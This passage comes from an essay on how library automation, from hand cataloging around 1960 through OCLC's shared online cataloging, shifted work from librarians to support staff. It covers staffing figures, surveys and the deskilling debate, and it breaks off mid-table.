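# How library automation changed professional work, and what it suggests about AI

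## Library work before computers

Library automation is the use of computers to keep a library's records: what it has on order, what it owns, what each item is about and who has borrowed it. People did this work by hand before libraries began to experiment with computers in the mid-1960s, starting with ordering, cataloging and lending. Graham (1988) explains in *The effects of automation in libraries* that the work suited computers because so much of it was repetitive and clerical and involved maintaining files. Computers have since taken over a large part of it. Librarians were a profession with its own graduate degree, and North American libraries have counted their staff for decades. Their experience therefore provides an unusually long record to compare with current forecasts about generative AI, the software that writes and analyses text on request.

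### One book, about 1960

In 1952 Harvard University Press published *A Documentary History of Chinese Communism*, by Conrad Brandt, Benjamin Schwartz and John K. Fairbank. *Automating Cataloging Functions in Conventional Libraries* (Fasana, 1963), a report for the US Air Force, uses the book's catalog card as an example. Suppose a large American university library bought a copy around 1960. Libraries divided the work of ordering and cataloging books in different ways, and the biggest had a department for each stage. The *Annual Report of the Librarian of Congress* (1964) lists separate divisions for orders, descriptive cataloging, subject cataloging, cards and catalog maintenance.

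A librarian chose each book, often with advice from a professor. A clerk checked the catalog to see whether the library already owned it, and typed the order. *The Catalog Card Problem* (Berkowitz, 1963) reported that the order form at the Catholic University of America in Washington had seven parts. One part was an order for ready-made catalog cards, and two others served as temporary slips in the library's files until the permanent cards were ready.

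When the book arrived, a cataloger recorded its authors, title, publisher, date, number of pages and series. The cataloger also chose the main entry, the name under which the main card would be filed, in this case Brandt. This work was close to routine when the title page was plain. Scientific works, foreign books and serials were harder, and the University of Michigan gave them to experienced librarians who worked without a reviser.

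The next step was authority control, which means keeping one agreed form for each name and subject so that readers find related items together. The second author appears on the title page as Benjamin Schwartz, but on the card as "Schwartz, Benjamin Isadore, 1916–", which distinguishes him from any other Benjamin Schwartz in the catalog. Someone had to find out his middle name and year of birth, or find the authority card where a colleague had already recorded them.

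Subject indexing, which meant assigning terms from a controlled list to describe what a work is about, required the most judgement. The cataloger gave this book the heading "Communism—China", where readers would also find books whose titles used quite different words. In a later guide for its catalogers, Tulane University recommends a separate, closer look at a book's content before choosing headings, because headings taken from the title alone can miss or mistake the subject. The cataloger also had to choose a single class number, since a book can have many entries in the catalog but only one place on the shelf. The number 951.05 put this book with the history of China, though it could have gone with works on communism.

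The cataloger's decisions went onto a master record, the unit card. Typists or a printing shop made copies, and a typist added a different heading at the top of each, so that readers could also find the book under Schwartz, Harvard's Russian Research Center, the center's series and the subject. Every retyped line needed proofreading. At the Air Force research library that Fasana studied, ordering, typing, checking and filing cost 18.5 cents a card, or about $1.30 for a set, not counting the cataloger's time. Clerks then filed the cards by hand and prepared the volume for the shelf. At the New York Public Library, bound books took a month on average to get from receipt to the last filed card, even after a reorganisation had sped up the process. Kingery, who headed the division responsible, reported this figure in *A Management Engineering Look at Cataloging* (1953).

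Libraries kept their circulation records, which tracked the lending and return of items, on paper. *Library Circulation Systems* (Surace, 1970) describes the common method. Each book had a card in a pocket. When a reader borrowed the book, an assistant entered the reader's name or number on the card, stamped the due date and filed it. When the book came back, an assistant found the card, returned it to the pocket and checked a second file to see whether another reader had asked for the book. To send overdue notices, staff searched the loan file and then looked up addresses in a register of borrowers. The work required accuracy more than judgement, and accuracy was hard to maintain. Stockton, a department head at the American University Library, named hand filing and the repeated copying of call numbers as the most notorious causes of error.

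A 1961 survey by the consultants George Fry & Associates, cited by Surace, found that a public library spent 8.6 staff hours on every thousand loans under this method, or about half a minute per loan. A rival method took 5.3 hours. Borrowers filled in a numbered slip themselves, and staff filed the slips by number, which made overdue loans easy to spot. However, nobody could look up where a particular book was, and none of the college and university libraries in the survey used the method. Some libraries had found a mechanical way around this problem. Kilgour recalls in *Marginal Punched Charge Card Form Facilitates Sending Overdue Notices* that, from the 1930s, punched cards allowed a single file to serve as a record of both books and dates.

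### Printed cards and copy cataloging

Original cataloging means writing a new record for an item, including its subject headings and class number. Copy cataloging means finding a record that another library has made and adapting it to the item in hand. Copying is much older than the computer. Melvil Dewey, who devised the decimal classification, argued for it in 1896. *Fifty Years Young* (Walter, 1952) quotes his argument that if 500 libraries buy a book, it is a waste for each to catalog what the national library's experts have already cataloged.

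By then, librarians had been trying to act on the idea for more than forty years. Yee (2009), in *Wholly Visionary*, traces the failures. Publishers would not supply advance copies, subscribers had to take all the records or none, and libraries used cards of different sizes and followed different rules. The Library of Congress succeeded. On 28 October 1901 it told some 500 libraries that it would sell them copies of its printed cards at cost plus ten per cent, with a ceiling of two cents for a single card. Walter counts 212 subscribers in the first year under a 1902 law that made the service permanent. In 1950 there were 8,947, and they bought 21.6 million cards. The Library printed its last card in 1997 (Library of Congress, 2015).

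The service depended on standards and also spread them. A uniform card size, which the American Library Association (ALA) had promoted since its early years, made exchange possible. British and American librarians agreed on a common set of cataloging rules in 1908. The cards also carried the Library of Congress's subject headings into libraries that had never had a subject catalog, which Yee thinks may explain why the headings became the national standard. In 1973, Kilgour criticized this uniformity in *Computer-Based Systems, A New Dimension to Library Cooperation*, complaining that librarians still printed certain notes on every card mostly out of habit. He had a stake in the criticism, because he ran a computer network that promised to free librarians from such habits.

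Staff using printed cards still had to change names and headings to match the forms in their own catalog, and add a call number. Catholic University had more to change than most libraries because it followed special headings and class numbers for religious books. In 1960, Berkowitz timed the work there with a stopwatch. He followed seventeen books through the cataloging division with Library of Congress cards, then sent the same books through again as original cataloging. For the eleven books whose cards were available, copying took 202 minutes of staff time and original cataloging took 349. Nearly two-thirds of the difference was clerical time, because staff didn't have to produce the cards on the division's automatic typewriter. Professional time fell only from 73 minutes to 58.

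Copying saved little money, $9.37 against $10.04, because the library had to pay for the cards. For four other books, the staff ordered cards that were unavailable, and trying to copy cost more than original cataloging would have. The sample was only seventeen books. The staff had also already handled each book once before they cataloged it the second time, so the study may well understate what copying saved. Fasana reports a bigger saving in the cataloger's own time, 8.5 minutes a book with Library of Congress copy and 15 without, but those were two different groups of books, and the group without copy may have been harder to catalog.

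The New York Public Library distinguished between catalogue cards and the information printed on them, a distinction that mattered later. In 1950–51 it bought 45 per cent of its new cards from the Library of Congress, printed 49 per cent itself and typed the rest. Kingery reports that a firm of management engineers studied the costs and advised the library to stop buying the cards but keep using their information.

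### Librarians and support staff

In 1960 the division between librarians and other library employees was only about two generations old. Around 1900, graduates of the new library schools began to fill posts once held by people who had learned on the job (Bordeianu and Seiser, *Paraprofessional Catalogers in ARL Libraries*, 1999). By the 1960s a librarian in a North American university normally had a college degree and a further year of library school. Everyone else was support staff, with titles such as clerk or assistant. Britain had the same two tiers, and Graham notes a substantial gap between them in pay and prospects.

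A list the ALA issued in 1948 divided library work into thirteen areas, from book selection to the care of shelves, each with both professional and nonprofessional duties. In *Professional Duties in University Libraries* (January 1965), Downs and Delzell compared the job descriptions of three large universities. Clerks at Illinois filed cards, recorded new arrivals, repaired books, made simple changes to catalog records and supervised student assistants. At Michigan, beginning librarians did copy cataloging, which meant adapting printed Library of Congress cards. They also did elementary reference and cataloging work and checked the clerks' filing.

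Professional duties were harder to define. Downs and Delzell admit that hardly anyone had tried to state the criteria. Their own list includes mature judgement, administrative authority, policy-making, a thorough knowledge of bibliographies, and command of a special subject or language. They also had a stake in the answer, because university librarians wanted the standing of academic staff, and the best argument against them was that so many spent their days filing and typing. By clearly separating professional from clerical duties, they were asserting what the sociologist Andrew Abbott would later call a jurisdiction, a profession's recognised claim to control a kind of work.

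Administrators thought that librarians should make up between a third and a half of a university library's staff, but many libraries had a far larger share. In *Ratio of Professional to Clerical Staff*, McNeal assembled figures in 1956 for fifty university libraries. At Illinois, the librarians' share fell from 82.5 per cent in 1940 to 54.3 per cent in 1954. The number of librarians rose from 94.5 full-time posts to 132, but other posts rose from 20 to about 111. McNeal attributes the general trend to growth and a shortage of librarians (library schools reported three to five openings for each graduate in 1954) and doubts that anyone had planned it. The professional share of staff was already falling in many libraries before cataloging was computerized, so any later fall should be compared with this earlier trend.

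### Tasks, jobs and checking

A task is a single piece of work, such as filing a card. A job is the bundle of tasks one person is paid to do, and its task mix is the share of working time each task takes. An Illinois clerk who no longer had to file would still have had to handle the mail, the repairs and the student assistants. Whether the job survived would depend on how much of the week the clerk had spent filing and how the library used the time saved.

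A machine can replace one task while making another more valuable, as the printing presses at the Library of Congress did. They spared thousands of local libraries the work of typing catalog cards. They also made each decision by a Washington cataloger more important, because a subject heading, whether well or badly chosen, now reached every library that bought the card.

Deskilling, the centre of Harry Braverman's theory of modern work, is a change in a job that lowers the knowledge or judgement it requires. It does not require a machine. The engineers who studied the New York Public Library in 1951 moved the investigation of names from individual catalogers to a separate section, which narrowed the cataloger's job. The same plan also widened the job by having each cataloger both describe books and choose subject headings, which separate staff had done before. Fasana divided the work further.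 In a trial at the Air Force library, a clerk checked names and subjects against the authority list before the cataloger saw the books, which came in batches of a hundred. One cataloger then needed minutes for a book, where the library's average had been two hours. This compares a short test with ordinary working life. Fasana credits the gain to the new division of labour and a handier printed list, although his employer was building a machine for the same library.

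Oversight is meaningful when the people checking have the knowledge, time, information and authority to find errors and change the result. The Michigan librarian who revised a clerk's filing could plausibly have all four, because she knew the rules, checking was part of her job, the cards were in front of her and she could move them. Subject headings were harder to check. A reviser who saw only the finished card could catch a misspelt name, but to notice a wrong heading she needed the book and the time to look inside it.

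## Shared cataloging by computer, 1965 to 1980

By 1971, libraries in the Ohio College Library Center (OCLC) could get the Library of Congress's cataloging over a telephone line instead of on printed cards. OCLC was the first large shared cataloging network. Members of such a network copy catalog records from a shared online database and add their own to it.

### How OCLC began

OCLC nearly began as a microfilm catalog. Rosenheck (1997) recounts that committees of Ohio librarians and college presidents had met at various times since 1951 to find ways of sharing books and holding down costs. By 1964 one committee was choosing between a microfilm and a computer catalog for the state's academic libraries, and all but one of its members preferred microfilm. In 1965 they brought in two consultants, Ralph Parker of the University of Missouri and Frederick Kilgour of Yale, who rejected both plans.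 Parker and Kilgour proposed that the libraries catalog their books directly into one shared online file, although no existing system could retrieve a single entry from an online catalog. The college presidents founded OCLC in July 1967, with Kilgour as director and a secretary as his only staff.

Grants of $239,000 paid for much of the early development. The state of Ohio then provided $581,000 over three years, while the libraries' share of the costs rose from a third to the full amount. After that, a library paid a fee the first time it used a record it had not entered itself, plus a charge for each card. Directors who had to find this money in their own budgets had a reason to leave posts vacant, regardless of how the computer changed the work.

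### Kilgour's economic argument

In 1969, two years before the online system started, Kilgour's *The Economic Goal of Library Automation* explained why he thought libraries needed it. The cost of educating a student at a private American university was rising by 7.5 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for costs in the whole economy. Academic libraries' operating costs per student were rising by just over 5 per cent a year. Costs rising at that rate double in about fourteen years, rather than the thirty-five they would take at 2 per cent.

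Kilgour took his explanation from the economist William Bowen. Across the economy, output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent a year, and wages grew with it. Universities had to raise salaries too, but their staff did not teach more students per hour each year, so the cost per student rose. Economists now call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, whose projections Kilgour also used. Kilgour believed libraries had the same problem. He wrote that catalogers still described books in essentially the medieval way, while a modern printing crew was about two thousand times as productive as a fast ninth-century scribe.

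Kilgour thought better management could not keep up with rising costs, because it could raise output only to a fixed ceiling. A punched-card system also gave only a single gain. Libraries needed a technology that would raise output per hour every year, at least as fast as costs rose, and he thought only the computer could do it. They would have to mechanise cataloging itself, not just print the same cards by computer. Kilgour expected rapid progress with description and looked forward to a machine that could read title pages. He was much less hopeful about subject headings and class numbers, which he thought would require efficient machine translation.

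OCLC aimed to slow the rise in library cost per student while giving students and faculty access to more of Ohio's books. Kilgour did not promise that libraries would spend less. In 1973 he doubted that any library had ever reduced its total spending through better procedures, since salaries kept going up. A library's budget could therefore grow even if it met his goal. Cutting posts would not be enough to meet the goal if the network's charges used up the savings on salaries.

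### What a MARC record holds

MARC, short for machine-readable cataloging, is the format in which libraries exchange catalog records. It was developed at the Library of Congress in the 1960s. A reader can tell the author from the title by their positions on a catalog card, but a computer program needs labels, which MARC supplies. The Library sent out its new records on magnetic tape every week. Few libraries had the equipment to use the tapes, but OCLC could use them for all its members at once.

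A MARC record divides the description of a book into numbered fields. In the record for *The impact of on-line cataloging on the operation of academic libraries* (Hewitt, 1976), a study of OCLC's first members, field 100 contains the author, "Hewitt, Joe Anderson, 1938–", with the name and year of birth in separate subfields. Field 245 contains the title and subtitle, field 260 the place, publisher and date, and field 300 the number of pages. Each of these fields has room for two indicators, codes that a program can act on. The second indicator for this title is 4, so a computer sorting titles skips the first four characters, "The" and a space. Field 008 gives the date, place and language of publication as a short string of codes. Field 040 identifies the library that created the record and the organisations that later modified it.

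In a MARC record, subject headings go into fields numbered in the 600s and additional authors into the 700s. The record for *A Documentary History of Chinese Communism* would have "Communism—China" in a 600s field and Benjamin Schwartz in a 700s field. The cataloger still had to choose the heading and establish Schwartz's middle name. But once the record existed, a program could produce every card in the set with the right heading at the top, and nobody had to retype or proofread them.

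### A book at the terminal

OCLC began with a slower service in July 1970. Members wrote Library of Congress card numbers on punched cards and posted them to Columbus in batches, and finished catalog cards came back after two weeks or more. *The Shared Cataloging System of the Ohio College Library Center* (Kilgour, Long and colleagues, 1972) put the cost at 6.57 cents a card, less than half that of older methods. However, libraries could change only the call number in the Library of Congress's cataloging.

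The online system started on 26 August 1971 at Ohio University in Athens. The head of cataloging entered the first book, a children's title, at ten in the morning, according to Ohio University's *University Libraries’ extraordinary legacy as the first library in the world*. *Alden Library at Ohio University Becomes the First Library*, on the website History of Information, reports that the staff cataloged 133 books that day.

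The cataloger sat at a screen and keyboard connected by telephone line to OCLC's computer. She first typed the book's Library of Congress card number, which she could often find on the back of the title page. If the book had no number or the search failed, she typed a key made from the first three letters of the author's name and the first three of the title, ignoring any opening article. For the book on Chinese communism, entered under Conrad Brandt, the key would have been "Bra,Doc". Another kind of key used the title alone.

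To find a match without reading through the whole file, the program treated the key as a number, multiplied it by 65,539, divided the result by the size of the index and used the remainder as the place to look. Answers rarely took more than five seconds to appear on the screen. If several books had the same key, the cataloger saw a numbered list and picked one.

She then compared the record with the book in her hand. If they matched and her library used Library of Congress call numbers, she only had to press two keys to order the cards. If her library used its own call numbers, she typed one in first. She could also delete a subject heading, correct a date or add a field. Her changes appeared on her own library's cards but did not change the shared record, so any mistake she had corrected was still there for the next library.

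A search for Brandt's book would probably have failed in 1971. *Joint Project Between Dartmouth and OCLC* (College & Research Libraries News, 1972) reported that the Library of Congress tapes in the file covered only about 200,000 books, all in English and published since 1969. When a search failed, the cataloger called up a blank form with the MARC field numbers on it. She filled it in by cataloging the book from scratch or typing in information from another source, such as a printed card. Other members could use the new record within seconds. If the Library of Congress later supplied a record for the same book, it replaced hers.

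When a library ordered catalog cards, the computer also added the library's symbol to the book's record. The file therefore showed which libraries owned which books, and staff could use it to borrow a book from a neighbouring library or decide not to buy one. The cards arrived in alphabetical order and in the library's own style. OCLC offered 24 basic layouts for Library of Congress call numbers alone. Clerks still had to file the cards, but the network removed most of the typing and some of the sorting.

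### How copying changes the hours

OCLC's planners assumed that an operator could process six titles an hour when the file already contained the records, but in practice operators processed about twice as many. Kilgour and colleagues expected the network to produce net savings once the largest libraries could find records for 65 per cent of their titles and the smallest for 95 per cent.

A calculation with invented figures shows why this share mattered so much. Suppose a department catalogs 20,000 titles a year, and an original record takes 2 hours of staff time while a copied one takes 0.4 hours.

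| | 50% copied | 90% copied |
|---|---:|---:|
| Titles with original records | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours of original cataloging | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Titles with copied records | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Hours of copying | 4,000 | 7,200 |
| Total hours | 24,000 | 11,200 |

The total falls by more than half, although neither task has become any faster, because each title that moves from original cataloging to copying saves 1.6 hours. If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, the department needs 5.6 posts instead of 12. Original cataloging falls from 83 to 36 per cent of the department's time, while copying takes 80 per cent more hours than before. The change would have left less work for librarians hired to do original cataloging and more for clerks hired to copy records.

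A department that kept all 24,000 hours and copied 90 per cent of its records could catalog nearly 43,000 titles, if it had that many to catalog. It could also work through a backlog or move staff elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on how much faster copying is than original cataloging. In Berkowitz's stopwatch test of printed cards, copying took 58 per cent as long, not the 20 per cent assumed here. With his ratio, the same rise in copying would cut total hours by only about a fifth. His library had to order cards and wait for them, so copying from an online network should have been faster. But a cataloger who distrusted the shared records and rechecked every line could lose much of the time saved.

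Even if the department copied every record, it would still need 8,000 hours. Copying therefore gave one large gain, spread over several years. After that, productivity could keep rising only if copying became faster or the work changed in some other way. By Kilgour's own standard, the move to copying was closer to the punched-card system he had dismissed than to the technology he wanted.

### The first staffing results

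Ohio University cataloged 33 per cent more books in its first year on the network and cut 17 posts by not replacing people who left. History of Information reports these figures without citing a source. It doesn't give the size of the original staff either, so although output per employee must have risen by more than 33 per cent, the exact increase is unknown.

Dartmouth College in New Hampshire tested the system for six months from January 1972, over a special 725-mile telephone line. Dartmouth then reported that it could do without seven full-time catalogers and part-time work equal to three more full-time posts, according to *Ivy Libraries to Use OCLC* in College & Research Libraries News. This was an estimate of labour saved, not a count of staff who had left. An evaluation that Rosenheck cites concluded that the salary savings would more than cover OCLC's projected charges.

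Cornell University committed itself to a small staff reduction, to help pay for the equipment, months before it expected to be online. The computer was part of the reason for the cut, but a budget agreement determined its timing and perhaps its size. Some OCLC members had left posts empty during the earlier postal service to save money for the online system. Most had not, and Kilgour and colleagues thought that perhaps half of those that went online were unsure whether the system would work or save anything.

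Joe Hewitt's study covered all 47 charter members, so it offers better evidence than accounts of single libraries. *The Impact of Automation on Job Requirements and Qualifications* (Xu, 1996) reports that 63 per cent of them had reduced their cataloging staff, with a net loss of 76.83 posts, or about 1.6 for each of the 47 libraries. If the total includes Ohio University's 17, that library accounts for more than a fifth of it.

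*The Development of OCLC in Three New Mexico Academic Libraries* (Mundorff, 1981) describes how Hewitt gathered his data. Librarians in his trial run would not fill in and return a seventeen-page questionnaire, so he telephoned library directors to arrange interviews. He held these between May and September 1974, up to three years after the libraries had gone online. Interviewing probably brought in more answers than a postal survey would have. However, Hewitt asked about changes after they had happened, and only at libraries that had joined OCLC. His figures therefore show what members did, but not how many of those posts would have gone anyway.

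Many American colleges were short of money in the early 1970s, and Macalester College in Minnesota cut its library staffing by more than half between 1970 and 1975 as its library budget fell by a third. Xu attributes the weaker demand for catalogers in the middle of the decade to economic conditions as well as to the new networks.

Hewitt's projections for other libraries, as Mundorff summarises them, were cautious. A library with enough staff had a somewhat better than even chance of being able to reduce its staff, but the chance that the reductions would cover the network's charges was considerably lower than even. The chance that the network would slow the rise in unit cost was 50 per cent or less. That last estimate is a poor result for OCLC, because Kilgour, its founder, had made slower cost growth its main economic purpose. However, OCLC was still young in 1974, and many members were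 not using it fully.

The clearest benefit Hewitt found was that books reached the shelves sooner, mainly because libraries got their cards faster. Delays fell in 83 per cent of cases where libraries used the database fully, but in only 9 per cent where they restricted its use. Some libraries would not accept records from other members, and Hewitt thought the quality of those records might have justified this restriction at the time.

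The network grew despite doubts about savings. OCLC opened full membership to libraries outside Ohio in 1977, and in 1978–79 it printed 101.6 million catalog cards, nearly five times as many as the Library of Congress had sold in 1950. Rosenheck cites Kilgour's 1973 remark that most members were already too committed to withdraw. A library that had let its typists go would have had to hire new ones if it left.

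### What became of the staff

A net count of posts does not show how many staff retired, resigned or moved to other posts. Attrition at Ohio University spared the remaining staff from dismissal, but it also eliminated jobs that new applicants might have filled. A College & Research Libraries News report on Dartmouth, Cornell and Yale described a growing shift of technical services staff, who order and catalog books, into other parts of the library, but gave no numbers. Cornell had retrained many of its technical staff before it went online.

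Not every library's staff shrank. *Bibliographic Control Problems and Organizational Change Issues* (Baldwin, 1976) quotes a survey of Ohio libraries that found no single pattern. Whether staff totals grew or declined seemed to depend on each library's mission and constraints.

In New Mexico the network took the place of new cataloging posts. Voters there approved a $10 million bond issue in 1972 to build up academic library collections over five years. Libraries could spend the money on books and new technology but not on extra catalogers, and the state expected them to manage with systems such as OCLC. A survey that counted only lost posts would have missed this effect. Mundorff visited three of the libraries in 1980 and found that services to readers had expanded, although at a higher cost, and that none had worked out what OCLC was costing or saving them in cataloging. One was so short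 of staff that it shut down one of its two terminals for at least two hours a day. Technicians, clerks and students did most of the work at the terminals, including the copying.

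## Cataloging moves from librarians to support staff, 1975 to 2000

New Mexico's division of labour became common between 1975 and 2000. Academic libraries across North America gave most of their copy cataloging to support staff, and many of the largest later gave them some of the original cataloging too. Librarians disagreed about whether this improved cataloging jobs or took the skill out of them.

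### One library, 1975 to 1982

Indiana University's library at Bloomington began using OCLC in October 1975, with four terminals. Support staff called Junior Catalogers adapted records from the Library of Congress. Librarians handled books with no record. They also handled books whose only record came from another OCLC member, because the quality of those records varied. In *Cataloging in Search of Catalogers*, Butler describes how this boundary moved. He worked in the department that took over much of the librarians' share.

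The library set up that department in 1977 with 23 support staff and three librarians. In its first year, the support staff could use another member's record only if the file also held a Library of Congress record for a different edition, from which they took the class number and headings. In August 1978 they each began spending an hour a day on a wider range of other members' records, starting with books in English, mostly literature. If a record lacked a class number they could verify or suitable Library of Congress subject headings, the book went to a librarian.

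Books piled up because the staff put their other work ahead of the daily hour of cataloging. In May 1979 the library assigned one person to cataloging full-time, and in November it formed a small section under a librarian who trained and supervised the staff. As they gained experience, they took on decisions that the 1978 rules had kept for librarians. They assigned class numbers, added and deleted subject headings, established new forms of names and worked in any western European language. The section still sent librarians books in east European languages or non-Roman alphabets, but few others. By 1982 it had six members.

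Support staff were now making the decisions that required the most judgement. They usually had another cataloger's choices to work from, which made the work easier, but they still had to notice when a choice was wrong. The library clearly came to trust them, but Butler gives no count of their errors, so how well they cataloged is unknown.

### How far the change went

Xu cites a 1979 report by Spyers-Duran that nonprofessional staff, helped by automation, did 80 to 90 per cent of all cataloging in many libraries, and a finding by Mandel (1992) that original cataloging made up only 20 per cent of one large university library's output in 1989. These figures are consistent, because if librarians at that library had done all the original cataloging and support staff all the copy cataloging, support staff would have cataloged 80 per cent of the books.

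Original cataloging moved later and less completely. In 1980 Braden and colleagues reported that support staff did some or all of it in 16.6 per cent of the larger OCLC libraries they surveyed. In 1990 Oberg, Mentges and colleagues surveyed members of the Association of Research Libraries (ARL), which include most of the largest research libraries in the United States and Canada, and a random sample of American colleges and universities. Their paper, *The Role, Status, and Working Conditions of Paraprofessionals*, uses "paraprofessional" for the upper tier of support staff, above the clerks. Mohr and Schuneman surveyed the 119 ARL members in 1995. Their paper, *Changing Roles*, also cites the 1980 result and two later surveys by Eskoz.

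The table gives the percentage of libraries in which support staff did each part of original cataloging.

| Survey | Libraries | Description | Class numbers | Subject headings |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eskoz, 1983–84 | Academic, various sizes | 30 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| Eskoz, 1986–87 | 40 of the same libraries | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Oberg and colleagues, 1990 | 390 colleges and universities | 23 | 22 | 16 |
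| Oberg and colleagues, 1990 | 77 ARL members | 51 | 36 | 36 |
| Mohr and Schuneman, 1995 | 83 ARL members | 75 | about 50 (nonfiction) | 49 |

The change between Eskoz's two surveys could easily be chance, since five percentage points of forty libraries is two libraries. The rise among ARL members after 1990 is much larger, but part of it may come from the surveys' wording, because Oberg and colleagues asked which tasks libraries regularly assigned to support staff, while Mohr and Schuneman counted any participation at all. Still, 64 of the libraries that answered in 1995 had support staff doing some original cataloging, which is more than half of all 119 members even if none of the libraries that didn't reply did.

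These surveys counted how many libraries had support staff catalog books, so a library where one assistant cataloged a few novels counted the same as one where support staff did nearly everything. Support staff were more likely to get tasks with detailed written rules. Of 63 libraries that listed the tasks in 1995, 62 had support staff describing books and 53 had them classifying literature, for which standard tables exist. Only 41 had them choosing subject headings, for which the rules were less detailed.

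The shift to support staff had gone much further in copying records. In 1990, 92 per cent of ARL members regularly had support staff copy Library of Congress records, and 91 per cent had them copy other members' records. In the broader sample the figures were 61 and 49 per cent. But a 2011 survey of about 75 academic libraries, cited in Zhu's *The Role of Paraprofessionals in Technical Services in Academic Libraries*, found that librarians still routinely copied records in 59 per cent of them.

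### Why libraries handed over the work

Shared records made it possible to move cataloging from librarians to support staff. An employee adapting a shared record had to understand cataloging terms, use a terminal and learn the network's codes, but did not need a library degree. Libraries also moved the work for reasons that had little to do with computers. Oberg's *The Emergence of the Paraprofessional in Academic Libraries* cites tight budgets, a shortage of qualified librarians and the spread of faculty status. After the Association of College and Research Libraries adopted standards for faculty status in 1971, more librarians had to teach, publish and sit on committees, which left less time for cataloging. By 1985, according to Xu, catalogers were so hard to find that their professional association set up a task force.

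About a quarter of the libraries in the 1990 survey had more support staff and fewer librarians than in the past, while 40 to 44 per cent reported no change in the ratio. Oberg and colleagues did not ask whether administrators had replaced librarians with support staff, or why, so the survey cannot separate the effects of shared records and tight budgets. The librarians' share of university library staff had also been falling in many places since well before OCLC.

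Mohr and Schuneman asked cataloging heads why they gave cataloging work to support staff. The most common answer, from 39 of 62, was career development for the support staff. Another 38 answers mentioned cost or more original work than the librarians could handle, and 27 heads gave both of those reasons. Managers may prefer to cite staff development rather than savings, so the order of these answers is little evidence of which reasons mattered most.

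In 19 of the libraries, support staff did no original cataloging. Of the 17 heads of these libraries who gave reasons, nine thought the work should belong to librarians, eight cited civil service rules, union contracts or similar restrictions, and only three thought their support staff inexperienced or otherwise unsuited to it. These libraries could draw on much the same shared records as the others, so the technology alone did not determine who did the work.

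### The argument over deskilling

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, published *Labor and Monopoly Capital* in 1974. He argued that employers cheapen skilled work by dividing it. A craftsman both plans a job and carries it out. Managers give the planning to a few people and split the rest into steps that less skilled workers can do for lower wages. Workers who know only one step are easier to replace and have less bargaining power. Braverman thought that this was happening in offices as it had in factories, and that machinery helped because managers could build the planning into it.

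Shared cataloging resembles this in that a single cataloger decides what a book is about, and employees in hundreds of other libraries copy the decision. Zhu quotes the librarian Rory Litwin's description of support staff loading records that contain "intellectual labor done elsewhere". Roma Harris, whose 1992 article Mohr and Schuneman discuss, argued that catalogers had lost control of their field's knowledge to the networks. The catalogers who remained had to catalog whatever lacked a record, and could no longer specialise in a subject. Braverman's account fits the support staff less well, because many of them had spent their days typing and filing, and copying catalog records was a step up.

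Allen Veaner, a library administrator, claimed in 1984 that librarians and support staff had both gained. Johnson's *The Changing Nature of Jobs* quotes Veaner's argument that once a technology takes over complex but routine mental work, that work moves down the hierarchy. In his view, librarians then have time for planning and analysis, and support staff get more interesting jobs. Brian Nettlefold argued similarly in 1989 that new professions resist handing work to assistants, but established ones encourage it.

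Veaner argued in 1982 that librarianship would be a craft if a clerk could learn each harder task on the job and gradually rise to the top. He held instead that support staff and librarians did different kinds of work. Support staff ran the processes, while librarians with graduate training designed services, solved problems and set policy. But Indiana's support staff learned to choose subject headings on the job. By Veaner's test, much of cataloging was therefore craft work, and librarians gained from giving it up only if they found better work to do.

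Suzanne Iacono and Rob Kling, who studied clerical work in computerised offices, concluded in 1987 that whether technology improves or degrades a job depends on how managers organise the work. Indiana, for example, changed its division of labour several times in seven years while using the same network, although the network's database was growing. However, Iacono and Kling's view gives little help in predicting how managers will choose.

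### Three jobs in one college library

Johnson, a library director in Minnesota, wanted to know whether automation had upgraded support jobs. She found no earlier study that followed such jobs in libraries over time. In a 1996 study, she compared three job descriptions from the cataloging department of a small private college, which began using OCLC in 1976.

| | 1975 | 1981 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
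| Main duties | Maintaining card files, supervising student filers, searching printed sources for records to copy | Finding and adapting OCLC records, maintaining the file of cards in shelf order | Maintaining the database, supervising catalog entries, cataloging media |
| Stated requirements | High school | Two years of college, a year's experience, computer training, typing | Two years' experience as a library technical assistant |
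| Raters' scores | 503, 688, 673 | 667, 657, 613 | 771, 640, 685 |
| Mean score | 621 | 645 | 698 |

Three people rated each job with the Position Analysis Questionnaire, a standard set of 187 questions about what a worker does. One was a librarian who knew the job at the time, another was a librarian in a similar post elsewhere, and the third was a member of the library's staff who knew the job and may have held it. A company in Utah turned their answers into an overall score and separate scores on thirteen dimensions, such as decision-making, clerical work and supervision.

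Johnson expected clear differences between the jobs. The mean score rose by 77 points, which she attributes to the higher educational requirements, but the differences between the jobs were not statistically significant. She used analysis of variance, which compares the variation between jobs with the variation among people rating the same job. On the thirteen dimensions, raters of the same job differed from each other more than the jobs did (a mean square of 0.28 against 0.08). A test of whether the jobs had different profiles gave an F value of 1.42, below the roughly 1.67 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level in a study of this size. More detailed scores gave the same result.

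The rise in the mean depends on the scores from the first rater listed for each job. Without those three scores, the mean falls from 681 to 635, then rises to 663. Scores for the 1975 job ranged from 503 to 688, a spread more than twice the rise in the mean between 1975 and 1990.

The standard score for supervision stayed near 0.9 in 1975 and 1981, then fell to 0.65 in 1990, when there were no more cards for students to file. Supervision was the highest-ranking item in the 1975 job, but by 1990 the top item concerned machines and equipment. The score for decision-making and general responsibility rose from −0.35 to 0.07, and the score for repetitive work fell from 0.48 to 0.16. Johnson concludes that the college had replaced old duties with new ones and narrowed the job rather than upgraded it. That is a reasonable reading of the drop in supervision, but the scores for decisions and repetition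 suggest that the job improved, and all these changes are small enough to be noise.

Nine ratings of three jobs in one department could reveal only a very large change. The raters worked from written descriptions, which can differ from what an employee actually does, and none was an experienced job analyst. Johnson suspected that the questionnaire was too general. Its items cover broad kinds of activity, such as inspecting things, so it may not distinguish inspecting a card from inspecting a database record. Her results do not support Veaner's claim that support jobs had grown richer, but they are far too weak to refute it. Her study also did not rate the librarians' jobs, so it could not show how the department as a whole had changed.

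### How clerks can gain skill while the average falls

An example with invented figures shows why Braverman and Veaner could both find evidence for their views in the same department. Suppose typing and filing have a skill score of 1, copy cataloging 3 and original cataloging 5. Three librarians do only original cataloging, and three clerks type and file. Everyone works the same hours, so the department's average score is 3.

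The library then joins a network and needs much less original cataloging. When two of the librarians leave, it does not replace them. The remaining librarian spends three-quarters of her time on original cataloging and a quarter on difficult copying. The clerks spend half their time copying and half on their old work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
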